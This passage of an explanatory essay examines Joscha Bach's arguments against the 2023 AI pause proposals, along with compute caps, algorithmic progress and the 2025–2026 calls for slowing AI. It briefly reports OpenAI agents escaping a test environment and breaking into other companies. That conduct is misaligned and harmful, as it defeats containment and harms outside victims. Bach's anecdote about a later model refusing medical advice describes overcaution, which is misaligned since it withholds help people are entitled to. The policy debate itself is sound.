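# Joscha Bach's opposition to the 2023 proposals to pause AI development

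## What the 2023 pause proposals asked for, and what Bach said about them

Joscha Bach is a German cognitive scientist and AI researcher who argued against stopping or slowing AI development in several long interviews in 2023. Two proposals in March of that year had brought the idea of a halt to a wide public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most capable AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about AI since the early 2000s, called for a stop with no end date. Bach's recorded remarks are much more relevant to Yudkowsky's proposal than to the institute's.

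### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and commonly known as the pause letter, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. (Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, before anyone uses it.) The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The institute did not explain how anyone would verify compliance, as Fortune (2023) noted in its report of 29 March.

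During the six months, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that met them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would work with policymakers to set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm and secure public money for safety research.

The institute asked labs to step back from the race towards ever larger and less predictable models, not for a "pause on AI development in general". It urged them to keep improving the accuracy, interpretability and robustness of the systems they already had. The demand affected only the very few companies that could train anything beyond GPT-4. As precedents, the institute cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous),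 which it described as technologies that society had paused.

The letter left the length of the pause unclear. It asked for at least six months, but the institute also wrote that labs should develop powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, with no date for meeting that test. In an online discussion of the letter, *FLI open letter*, one participant declined to sign because he did not believe that any protocol could prove a future system safe beyond a reasonable doubt, in six months or any other period. Another replied that the letter said "at least" six months, so someone with his doubts could sign it to support an indefinite pause. The first participant conceded the point but, after a night's thought, still did not sign, mainly because he distrusted what governments would do with the power.

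By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In the first days the list was easy to add false names to, and Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, was briefly listed although he had not signed.

### Why people signed

Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the Mila research institute in Montreal, explained on his website why he signed the pause letter. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but progress had sped up unexpectedly and ChatGPT had changed how companies behaved. He thought commercial competition now rewarded the less cautious firms, and he feared that the others would become less open to keep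 up. He suspected that many people inside the companies hoped for regulation, because rules that bound everyone would stop careful firms from being at a disadvantage.

His worries were mostly about people. He wrote that GPT-4 would not become autonomous, and that the letter did not claim it would. He thought malicious or careless people were likely to use such tools and their successors in dangerous ways, above all to manipulate public opinion. He also worried that power might become concentrated in a few individuals, companies or countries. He wanted society to accept some slowing of technical progress, as it had with drugs, aviation and chemicals, but he also wanted more public money for AI in health research and climate work.

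Bengio called the hope that the labs would stop "slim". He answered the objection that six months was too short to matter by comparing the pause to climate policy, where efforts so far have also fallen short but nobody concludes that they should end.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports why early signatories signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote it for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke in person with 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope that the pause would happen, and several doubted that it was the right step. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Most respondents did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe.

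All of them, though, thought the pace of development was wrong. Some signed to reach developers, others to push regulators to act or to get the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious in a market where slowing down alone meant losing ground. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, gave the argument closest to the institute's own. Software makers usually release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it, but he thought that with this technology people might someday get only one attempt.

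Struckman and Kupiec warn that their sample was tiny and biased, since it included only signatories who chose to answer. Their 37 replies are too few to establish what tens of thousands of signatories thought. Still, most of the respondents already believed that the labs would never have stopped, so a critic of the letter has to do more than argue that point. The critic has to address the claim the respondents shared, that AI was moving too fast and that saying so publicly, in numbers, could do some good.

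### Yudkowsky's indefinite stop

Yudkowsky (2023) replied to the letter in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in Time magazine on 29 March. He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected those who had signed. He had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". Business Insider reported that he wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban.

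In most fields, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME, people learn from their mistakes and try again, but the first serious mistake with an AI much more intelligent than its makers would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. He wrote that getting something right on "the first really critical try" is an extraordinary thing to ask of any science, and that AI research was not close to being able to do it. If the field were held to the engineering standards of an ordinary road bridge, he said, it would have to close the next day. He also argued that work on making AI more capable was running far ahead of work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want.

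Near the end of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs. The Future of Life Institute never raised that risk.

The two proposals differ enough that a strong objection to one can be weak against the other. The institute wanted training to resume after people completed a task that could in principle be finished. Yudkowsky saw no plan that would be ready in any reasonable time, and set no date for training to resume. The institute listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of human control, while Yudkowsky wrote about extinction. The institute appealed first to companies and then to governments, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal depends on states enforcing the halt against one another.

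### The record of Bach's statements

Bach studies how minds work and whether a machine could have one. He wrote *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*, and an Intel podcast introduced him as a principal researcher at Intel Labs who would discuss machine consciousness.

Bach had doubts about delay before the letter appeared. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 083*, from a conversation shortly before GPT-4 came out, he sorted responses to AI into three camps. The first tries to align AI output with human values. The second wants regulation to soften AI's effects on jobs, politics and existing industries. The third, which he associated with effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation), fears for humanity's survival and often focuses on delaying research and keeping breakthroughs unpublished. He thought all three faced the same limit,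 because people cannot regulate or align a system that is too smart for them. But he thought people might still influence how such systems start out and whether the systems would want to deal with humans at all.

Bach's first debate after the letter was with one of its signatories, Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture. It appeared on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk as *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk*, dated 20 June 2023. According to the programme's summary, Bach argued that global control of AI was unrealistic and that regulation might address some concerns without stopping progress. Leahy answered that people have more control over the outcome than they suppose, that regulation was worth exploring despite its difficulties, and that the default path probably ends badly.

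Two interviews from that summer give Bach's views at much greater length. In episode 392 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, a discussion of about twenty minutes begins with Yudkowsky's warnings, and Bach responds directly to the Time article. Michaël Trazzi, host of The Inside View, had found the Leahy debate too short and recorded more than three hours with Bach, published as *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*.

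Neither man asks Bach about the pause letter in these exchanges. No remark of his that names the letter has surfaced, either from his X account (@Plinz) in the weeks after its release or from later, though he may well have made one. In the known record, he argues against stopping or slowing AI in general, and the Time article is the only one of the two proposals he demonstrably addressed.

In his interview with Trazzi, Bach kept returning to a world that never builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks) or that freezes itself in its present state. Trazzi kept objecting that he wanted neither, and that both he and Yudkowsky wanted time to build AGI safely. As a result, the two spent stretches of the interview arguing about different proposals.

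### Where he stood

Bach told Fridman that he took the danger "quite seriously". He was unconvinced by the counterarguments many people used to dismiss Yudkowsky, and said that the fear made "total sense" from Yudkowsky's own perspective. If machines gained control of processes that life on Earth depends on, and people could no longer influence them, large-scale disasters might follow.

In the same answer, Bach compared Yudkowsky to Ted Kaczynski, the American who sent mail bombs in a campaign against industrial society. He said explicitly that Yudkowsky would never do such a thing, but he saw in both men a fear of progress and a conviction that it leads only to ruin. He also worried that the Time article might frighten a reader into violence, and thought Yudkowsky would then bear some of the responsibility.

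Bach jokingly called himself a "longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good". He was replying to a chart Trazzi had drawn about a year before their interview, which sorted public figures by whether they expected AGI soon and whether they expected it to be good, and which put Bach near Yudkowsky. A longtermist gives great moral weight to the far future, and "doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. When asked to explain the label on The Inside View, Bach said that people will at some point share the planet with minds smarter and more conscious than their own, and that these minds will take over many decisions people make today. He said this counts as doom from a certain perspective, but he expected the decisions to be better.

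Bach and Yudkowsky both expected humans to stop being the planet's main decision-makers. Yudkowsky thought this would very probably kill them, while Bach called an AGI that deliberately wipes out humanity possible but "not super likely". Bach's view on timing was close to that of people who wanted a pause. He said AGI could arrive any day or take eighty years, and he leaned towards the next few years.

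Bach's opposition to a pause did not make him an accelerationist. Effective accelerationism is a half-joking movement for building AI as fast as possible. Its supporters believe that many competing AIs will keep one another in check, much as rival companies and states do. Bach told one of the movement's main thinkers that this was "a very beautiful position" but that he suspected it was wrong. His public comment on the movement was a joke. He wrote that accelerationists believe the paperclip maximizer and Roko's basilisk will be eternally at each other's throats, leaving humanity with free paperclips and a lovely afterlife. In AI folklore, the paperclip maximizer is a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips, and Roko's basilisk is a future AI that torments everyone who failed to help create it.

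Bach seems to have thought the flaw was that the balance of rivals might never form. A little later in the Lex Fridman Podcast, he suspected that the natural outcome is a single AI, since software has no body of its own to defend and two mature systems that meet could merge into one at least as good as the better of them. This also brings him closer to Yudkowsky, whose fear Fridman had just summarised as a first superintelligence that runs away with everything.

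Bach's views on speed are less clear. When Trazzi asked whether he feared a race to AGI or thought faster was better, he said "Neither". Later, when Trazzi suggested that some slowing down could be good even if Yudkowsky's full stop was impossible, Bach disagreed and said AI research was "still too slow". Yet he also wanted safety protocols like those in biotechnology, and he advised starting with something small, roughly a cat's mind, rather than waking up the whole internet and hoping for the best. The most consistent reading is that he wanted people to build AI cautiously but opposed any attempt to hold back its development. He opposed such attempts because he believed that nobody could enforce a halt, that delay does not improve a technology, and that a world without AGI would be much poorer.

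It is uncertain whether Bach still holds these views, because no later statement from him on a pause has been found, up to the end of 2026. The question came up again in September 2026. FQxI's *Could AI Become Conscious?* reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI said much the same later that day.

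## Whether a pause could be enforced

Bach's first reason for opposing a pause was that nobody could enforce it. His argument is scattered across his long interview with Trazzi, sometimes in answers to questions about other subjects, and parts of it concern humanity in general more than AI.

### Locusts, carbon and the lone abstainer

On The Inside View, Bach compared humanity to locusts. He described them as normally harmless grasshoppers that can switch to breeding and eating much faster. Once enough of them switch, the others have to follow or leave no offspring, and the swarm strips land that would have fed them for years. Bach said he might have the details about locusts wrong. He called their situation a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do well by cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other. People in one place could restrain themselves, he said,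 but other countries and groups within their own country would overtake them.

He was talking about technology and consumption at that point, and his remarks on the climate were not about AI either. He said that capturing carbon at an industrial plant takes more energy than burning it gave, so the easiest remedy is to leave it in the ground. He could imagine other remedies, such as growing forests and sinking the wood in the deep ocean, or putting dust into the atmosphere to cool the planet, but he doubted that the world could coordinate on any of them. Bengio had drawn the opposite lesson from climate policy.

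Bach thought the pressure would be at least as strong with AGI. AGI would be so useful and powerful that anyone without it would expect whoever had it to control the world. That gives every major player a reason to experiment, including those who think AGI is dangerous.

Later in the interview, Bach described two ways people escape prisoner's dilemmas. One is to pay somebody to punish cheats. For example, each driver would like to speed, but drivers pay taxes for police to enforce a speed limit, and on average they arrive sooner. The other is repetition, because players who expect to meet again have a reason to keep their word.

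Supporters of a pause want a limit that applies to everyone, like a speed limit. Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, two founders of the Future of Life Institute, said the race between companies was the reason for a collective pause, because a company that cannot slow down alone might be able to if its rivals did too. According to the summary of his Machine Learning Street Talk debate with Bach, Leahy thought that regulation was hard, but that with enough time and effort people could develop the coordination they needed as well as the technology. He did not expect natural limits on AI to make this unnecessary, because AI would probably endanger people before it reached those limits.

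Both sides agree about what happens to anyone who pauses alone, and they disagree about who could enforce a pause on everyone. A government can enforce one on companies in its own territory, but nobody does the same for governments. The threat of later punishment may not deter cheating much either, because if the first AGI really does decide who controls the world, there will be no later chance to punish whoever cheated.

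### What the nuclear treaties show

Trazzi saw many parallels between nuclear weapons and AI. Bach thought the history of the bomb counted against a halt. Once the bomb was possible, he said, the leading powers were never going to agree not to build it. Non-proliferation meant only that the states that had the bomb kept others from getting it.

Bach gave Ukraine as his example of what happens to a state that disarms. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for promises about its borders, and Bach said that nobody could enforce those promises once the weapons were gone. He called the agreement the "Belgrade Accord", but he evidently meant the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders but did not promise to defend them.

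Ukraine's experience is good evidence that a written promise means little unless someone is willing to enforce it, but it is weaker evidence about a pause in AI training. Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons, whereas a lab that pauses loses some months of its lead but keeps its models, chips and staff, and can start again the day it catches a rival cheating. Bach's account also leaves out the treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own nuclear tests and arsenals. Those treaties are arguably the closer precedent, because they bound the countries that were ahead.

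Bach said nuclear controls work as well as they do because the hard part of building a bomb is getting the plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes a large facility to make. The design, he said, has long been public. Inspectors can look for a large facility. He did not think AI was comparable to nuclear weapons "at this point". If AI has an equivalent of plutonium, it is compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a system), so whether a pause could be enforced depends largely on how much compute a dangerous system needs.

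### Who would carry on

Bach said that if the United States made it impossible or very expensive to build large language models, people in Russia, Iran and elsewhere would build them anyway. He added that a hedge fund "would be stupid not to try", and that others would build them in their basements.

Bach had some evidence that small groups could build large models, including Leahy's own career. Leahy was a student in Munich when he decided he could build something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He found enough cloud computing credits to train a model that Bach placed "somewhere in the ballpark". Trazzi answered that the model came a year or two after GPT-3 and was perhaps ten times smaller. He added that training runs had once cost ten or a hundred thousand dollars but were approaching a hundred million. Bach was unimpressed, because a major Hollywood film costs that much and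 investors could expect a much better return on AI.

A cost of a hundred million dollars would not stop a state or a large hedge fund. It does keep people working in basements from reaching the frontier, though they may reach the same level some years later.

Trazzi also replied that the leading labs could use their lead. He guessed that China, open-source developers and newer companies were two or three years behind, and thought three years might be enough for the careful labs to build safe AI before the others caught up. That plan looks worse now because the best open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) are Chinese and only some months behind the leaders. A lab that stopped for three years would lose its lead. But Bach's list of rule-breakers is also out of date, since the competitors who matter most for a short halt are a few large, well-known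 Chinese companies rather than Iran or people working in basements.

How much these rule-breakers matter also depends on how long the halt lasts and who has to join. A permanent worldwide ban fails if one capable group ever breaks it. The pause letter asked a few companies to hold off training their next models for at least six months. People working in basements were not going to train a successor to GPT-4 in that time, so the halt could have achieved the institute's aim without their cooperation. Bach's point about competition still applies to the companies, since each would lose ground by stopping alone. But a temporary halt by a few firms would be far easier to coordinate than a permanent one by every state.

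When Trazzi suggested a partial slowdown, Bach answered that research was still too slow. He was arguing that a slowdown is undesirable, which doesn't show that a partial one is impossible. The letter is more open to criticism where the institute wanted no powerful systems developed until people were confident of their effects, because a halt on those terms could last for years.

### Existing models and leaner methods

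Bach also doubted that anyone could say what to forbid. Even if all large training runs stopped, people would still have the existing models, which in 2023 included Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta had released. Bach imagined an architecture of a hundred modules, each a language model doing the job of a brain area. He thought this might be enough for AGI, or that the existing models might be able to write the code for the rest. To rule that out, he argued, governments would probably have to return to technology from before 2023, and maybe outlaw GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) beyond a certain scale.

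Bach also thought a halt might lead researchers to drop large language models and look for designs that needed fewer resources, which might be "even more dangerous". Current methods seemed extremely wasteful to him, since people become intelligent with far less data and far slower hardware. He concluded that a halt was "not a practical option".

Nobody is known to have built AGI out of the 2023 Llama weights, so the first of these worries remains a guess. There is much better evidence for the second. Researchers call improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute algorithmic progress, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure it. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and then fitted the relation

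C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability and F is the compute that went into training it. The number k says how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the methods. From three generations of Llama models, each trained at several sizes with one recipe, they got an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

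The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no progress) to 50 depending on which Llama generation supplies k. But in their central estimates, Ho and colleagues found that the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units of capability a year, and that better methods alone would give about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed. On those numbers, a perfectly enforced freeze on the size of training runs would still allow a little over half of that progress.

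If a regulator capped each training run at 10^26 operations and efficiency improved sixfold a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of about 2.4 (the square root of six) in six months. A developer who stayed at the cap would then get what would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 operations when the cap began. That figure would reach 6 × 10^26 after a year and 3.6 × 10^27 after two. To hold capability still, the regulator would have to lower the cap to about 41% of its original level after six months and to a sixth after a year.

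Anthropic's own figures suggest that a fixed cap at this level would already be too loose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A law with the cap in the example would have allowed those models.

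Bach was right, then, that a lasting freeze would mean going backwards, because the permitted amount of compute would have to keep shrinking until the limit covered hardware that a great many people own. The problem is much smaller over six months. By the same arithmetic, a rival with a hundredth of the leaders' compute and access to the same improvements in method would need about two and a half years to reach what the leaders can do today. A cap could therefore hold off such a rival throughout a six-month pause, but not indefinitely under a permanent ban.

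Compute limits also slow progress more than this arithmetic suggests, because researchers need compute to find better methods. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some methods also help much only in large runs. Davidson (2026) illustrated this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers, in which one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of progress at every scale because they lacked the data to test anything else. If Davidson's pattern is common, people with little hardware gain less than sixfold a year, and a cap would deny everyone some of the improvements that appear only in runs above it.

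### What the labs did

No lab paused in 2023, as Bach's argument predicts, but most of the signatories who answered Struckman and Kupiec had expected this too. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report comparing the pause letter with a later one, the 2023 call came from outside the industry and no core figures from the leading companies took part. No government imposed the moratorium that the institute had wanted as a fallback, so 2023 tested only voluntary restraint and provides little evidence about whether a moratorium could have been enforced.

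Anthropic's record is better evidence for Bach. The company, founded with safety as its main purpose, had committed to pausing under certain conditions whatever its competitors did, but it dropped those unilateral commitments in February 2026. Critics held this against it in a statement that The Next Web covered in November 2026 (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). But OpenAI halted some of its own training for short periods in 2026, so competition does not rule out every unilateral pause.

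### The calls for restraint in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), this time without setting a number of months. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed "safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people have signed, 5,000 of them through the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

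Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) listed Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the retired American admiral Mike Mullen and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon among the signatories. Russell, who had also signed the pause letter, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice it would be a ban until someone could meet the conditions. That makes it much more open to Bach's objections than a six-month pause, and the statement contains nothing about enforcement.

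The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) nine months later worked at the labs themselves. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause.

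An early count of the open letter's signatories was 1,171, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher number the next day. They included Dario Amodei, Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Huxiu reported that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed it the same day and said that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation was the greater danger.

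The signatories accepted Bach's premise almost entirely. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". They concluded, as Tegmark and Tallinn had, that the companies need a way to slow down together. They also admitted that the tools for doing so do not exist yet, which counts in Bach's favor three years on.

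Some of those tools have now been proposed. In November 2026 Pachocki suggested that labs measure progress by pretraining loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each lab would commit to stop at an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The pause letter covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4" without saying how to measure power, and loss would be one way to measure it. Loss also reflects gains from more efficient training methods, which a compute cap would miss. A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, made this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But as Kaplan explained, pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss alone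 would not restrict that stage or Bach's hundred modules made from existing models.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting research that makes AI more capable instead. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors would check, and no company could use more than a set share of it for this research. The rest could serve customers or go to safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the point at which AI research starts to accelerate itself out of control by one year. They think a year is most likely not enough, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

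Such a scheme could work among American companies if Congress required it, though the bills before Congress have not yet passed. A more durable scheme would need China's cooperation, but by September 2026 China was calling the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

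## Whether delay makes AI safer

Bach thought a pause would do no good even if governments could enforce it. On The Inside View, Trazzi told him that Yudkowsky only wanted a delay so that people could build AI safely. "Whenever does anything get better when you delay it?" Bach replied. He asked whether anyone had ever seen evidence of that, and said that a delayed thing just happens later or not at all.

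Trazzi's example was nuclear war. He said people had tried to delay it at moments such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when, as he recalled, an American general decided not to launch. The best-known such story is about a Soviet naval officer, Vasily Arkhipov, who refused to approve firing a nuclear torpedo. Bach answered that nobody had planned a war and then put it off. He said both sides decided that Cuba was not worth destroying the world for, and everything stayed as it was.

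Bach was right about the nuclear war example. Nobody wants a nuclear war, even an improved one, so the fact that none happened can't show that waiting improves things. Trazzi needed an example of a technology that people wanted and that became safer because someone delayed it. He didn't offer one, and instead asked whether any technology was not worth pursuing. Bach replied that the rise of a technological species was probably a disaster for most other life on Earth, much like an asteroid or a supervolcano. That answer fits poorly with his challenge, because the species that died out had no chance to learn from the disaster.

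### Learning from use

Bach mainly compared AI to cars. He said that cars can be very dangerous, but that slowing down research, building and experimentation would have made them come "later and worse" rather than made them safe. He thought that developing the internet more slowly would have given regulators time to catch up and block innovation, and that people might have been stuck with something like teletext, the pages of text that broadcasters once sent to television sets.

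Trazzi pointed out that the internet does have laws, such as those against images of child abuse. Bach agreed, but said these laws were all responses to things that had gone wrong. He said they reduce the harm while still letting software companies work, though only shutting down the internet could eliminate it.

Trazzi asked Bach whether people should wait for bad things to happen with AI and then vote on what to forbid. Bach did not quite say yes, and turned to self-driving cars, which he thought many people feared for no good reason. He had just conceded that AI could be the first technology for which giving people more power does not turn out well, though he would find that "somewhat surprising". Much of his case depends on AI not being this exception, but supporters of a pause think it is.

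The history of the car supports part of what he said. In 1921 about 24 Americans died for every 100 million miles driven, and today a little over one does. Engineers and legislators learned much of what they needed from crashes, but they learned slowly. Congress did not provide for federal safety standards for cars until 1966, after three decades in which more than 30,000 Americans died on the roads in most years.

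The faster a technology spreads, the more harm it can do during that lag. If legislators need ten years to respond to a danger, a technology that kills 1,000 people a year will kill 10,000 before they act, and one that has spread ten times as far will kill 100,000. Slower growth would also slow engineers, who learn from each new design, so Bach has a point about research. But the car shows only that people need experience to make a technology safe, not that they need to get it quickly.

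The pause letter would also have left the experience largely intact, since it covered only the training of larger models. People would have kept finding faults in GPT-4 and its rivals during the six months, though they could not have found faults that appear only in larger models.

### The case against rules made in advance

Bach told Trazzi that any slowdown would need regulation, and that regulators currently have the wrong incentives. He expected their rules to prevent useful AI but not dangerous AI. His example was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. He thought its most visible result was the cookie banner, which he said people click away dozens of times a day. He said that hackers still steal data, companies such as the credit agency Equifax still leak it, and nobody holds the regulators accountable.

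The example is a bit unfair. Hackers broke into Equifax, an American company, in 2017, a year before the GDPR took effect, and cookie banners come in large part from an older European directive. Bach's other European example looks even weaker in hindsight. He objected to a proposed ban on using AI to model emotions, because such a tool could help psychologists or let people track their own moods. The rule the EU passed in its 2024 AI Act is close to the kind he said he wanted. It forbids inferring people's emotions only at work and in education, with exceptions for medicine and safety.

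Bach was more worried that developers would need a licence to build AI. He said some people wanted an "Internet FDA", named after the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve drugs before they can be sold in the United States. Under such a system, the founder of a new Facebook would first have to pay millions or even a billion dollars for approval. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that if OpenAI persuaded the United States to require a similar process before anyone could train a language model, "a small group of kids" could no longer get together and build one. This is regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to keep out competitors.

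Bach said OpenAI and Google were good things as long as others could still compete with them, and he thought open-source developers acted as a check on them. His suspicion had some basis, since Sam Altman had asked a Senate committee in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models.

How much a licence requirement hurts small groups depends on which models it covers. A fee of a few million dollars would stop a group of students but matter little to a company that spends a hundred million on a training run. A licence required only for models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have affected the students in 2023, because they could not have trained such a model anyway. It would start to affect smaller groups once better methods let them train models that powerful.

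Bach also thought that people who judge risks overlook the benefits lost by preventing something. He said that ethics committees have every reason to prevent things and that nobody asks them what was lost as a result. A red team looks for ways a product could do harm, and he wanted every company with a red team to add a green team that would look for the benefits people would lose without the product. He argued that if a red team had reviewed the internet in advance, it would have found pornography and much else, and there would probably be no internet.

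Bach told a story about a sick dog. After the vets had found nothing, its owner described the symptoms to an early version of ChatGPT and took the suggested diagnosis back to a vet, who thought it made sense. The dog lived. Bach said a later version would refuse to give medical advice, even for an animal. The harm from such a refusal is hard to see because nobody reports a death that the advice might have prevented.

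That is a good argument about committees but a much less convincing one about companies, although Bach said that companies have no incentive to form green teams either. A company that sells AI already employs many people to think about what customers would gain from its next model. Trazzi similarly said that most of the money and pressure was pushing AI forward.

### What Bach would accept

Bach told Trazzi that a lot of AI regulation could be beneficial, though he did not see how anyone could enact it at that time. He wanted legislators to point to problems that had already emerged. He also wanted limits to suit the setting. He thought adults should be able to use a language model as freely as they borrow books from a library, but a model that advises a bank's customers or helps in a school should be restricted to that job. He thought whether the police should use face recognition depended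 on the particular use. He told Fridman that society needs protection against corporate overreach.

When Trazzi asked which AI regulation he would pass as president, Bach proposed a rule for all legislation. Anyone who changes a law would have to predict what good it will do and name a measure of success. If the law missed its target after, say, two years, it would lapse. He added that it may be too early to pass a law if nobody can yet say how to measure its effect.

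A six-month pause would meet part of this test because it has an end date. But the Future of Life Institute didn't specify how to measure whether the pause had worked, and the phrase "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" doesn't provide a measure.

### Accidents that nobody can undo

People can learn from accidents only if someone survives them, so the history of the car is no guide to AI if Yudkowsky is right that the first serious mistake would kill everyone. Bach thought such an outcome unlikely, so he and Yudkowsky disagree more about the size of this risk than about how people learn.

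Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI in 2023, gave a version of the argument that does not depend on Yudkowsky's certainty. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), he said that people can end a pause whenever they like but cannot take back a superhuman intelligence. That is a reason to prefer the reversible choice when both look equally uncertain.

His host, Spencer Greenberg, raised the idea that labs can make AI safe step by step, by building a model, fixing its faults and building the next, but he doubted that this works if the steps are too big. He compared GPT-2, which could write cute stories, with GPT-4, which felt to him like a digital intern. Meindertsma added that labs take big steps partly because training runs are so expensive that they want a large improvement from each one. He said the labs could not predict what their next model would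 be able to do, whereas a car maker who changes the brakes has a fair idea of what the new car will do.

PauseAI wanted the largest training runs to stop until developers could make AI "provably safe". On Clearer Thinking, Meindertsma admitted that he did not know how to define this, how to build such a system or whether anyone could. Greenberg objected that even a flashlight isn't provably safe, since you can hit someone over the head with it. The proposal is weak here because a pause that people can reverse in principle may last indefinitely if nobody can say when to reverse it.

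Events since then have mostly supported Bach's position. In 2024, Meindertsma thought the next training run had more than a 1% chance of producing a dangerous AI. Labs have since trained many models that are more capable, and people have survived the accidents and fixed some of their causes. But this is weak evidence about a 1% risk, and even weaker evidence about models that do not exist yet.

The precedents that the pause letter cited show that societies can hold back, but most of them are poor answers to Bach's challenge. People came to reject eugenics, and no one is waiting for a safer version. No one is known to have cloned a human being, which fits Bach's "not at all". Gain-of-function research comes closest. The US government stopped funding some of these experiments in October 2014 and resumed in December 2017 with a new system of review, so a pause did produce rules, though scientists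 still argue about whether the rules are any good.

### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is a better precedent for delay than the cases in the letter. The West German company Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In September 1960 an American firm, Merrell, applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who had just started at the FDA, thought the evidence of safety was thin. The law gave the agency sixty days to object, and she kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted that period. After British doctors reported nerve damage in patients, she also asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

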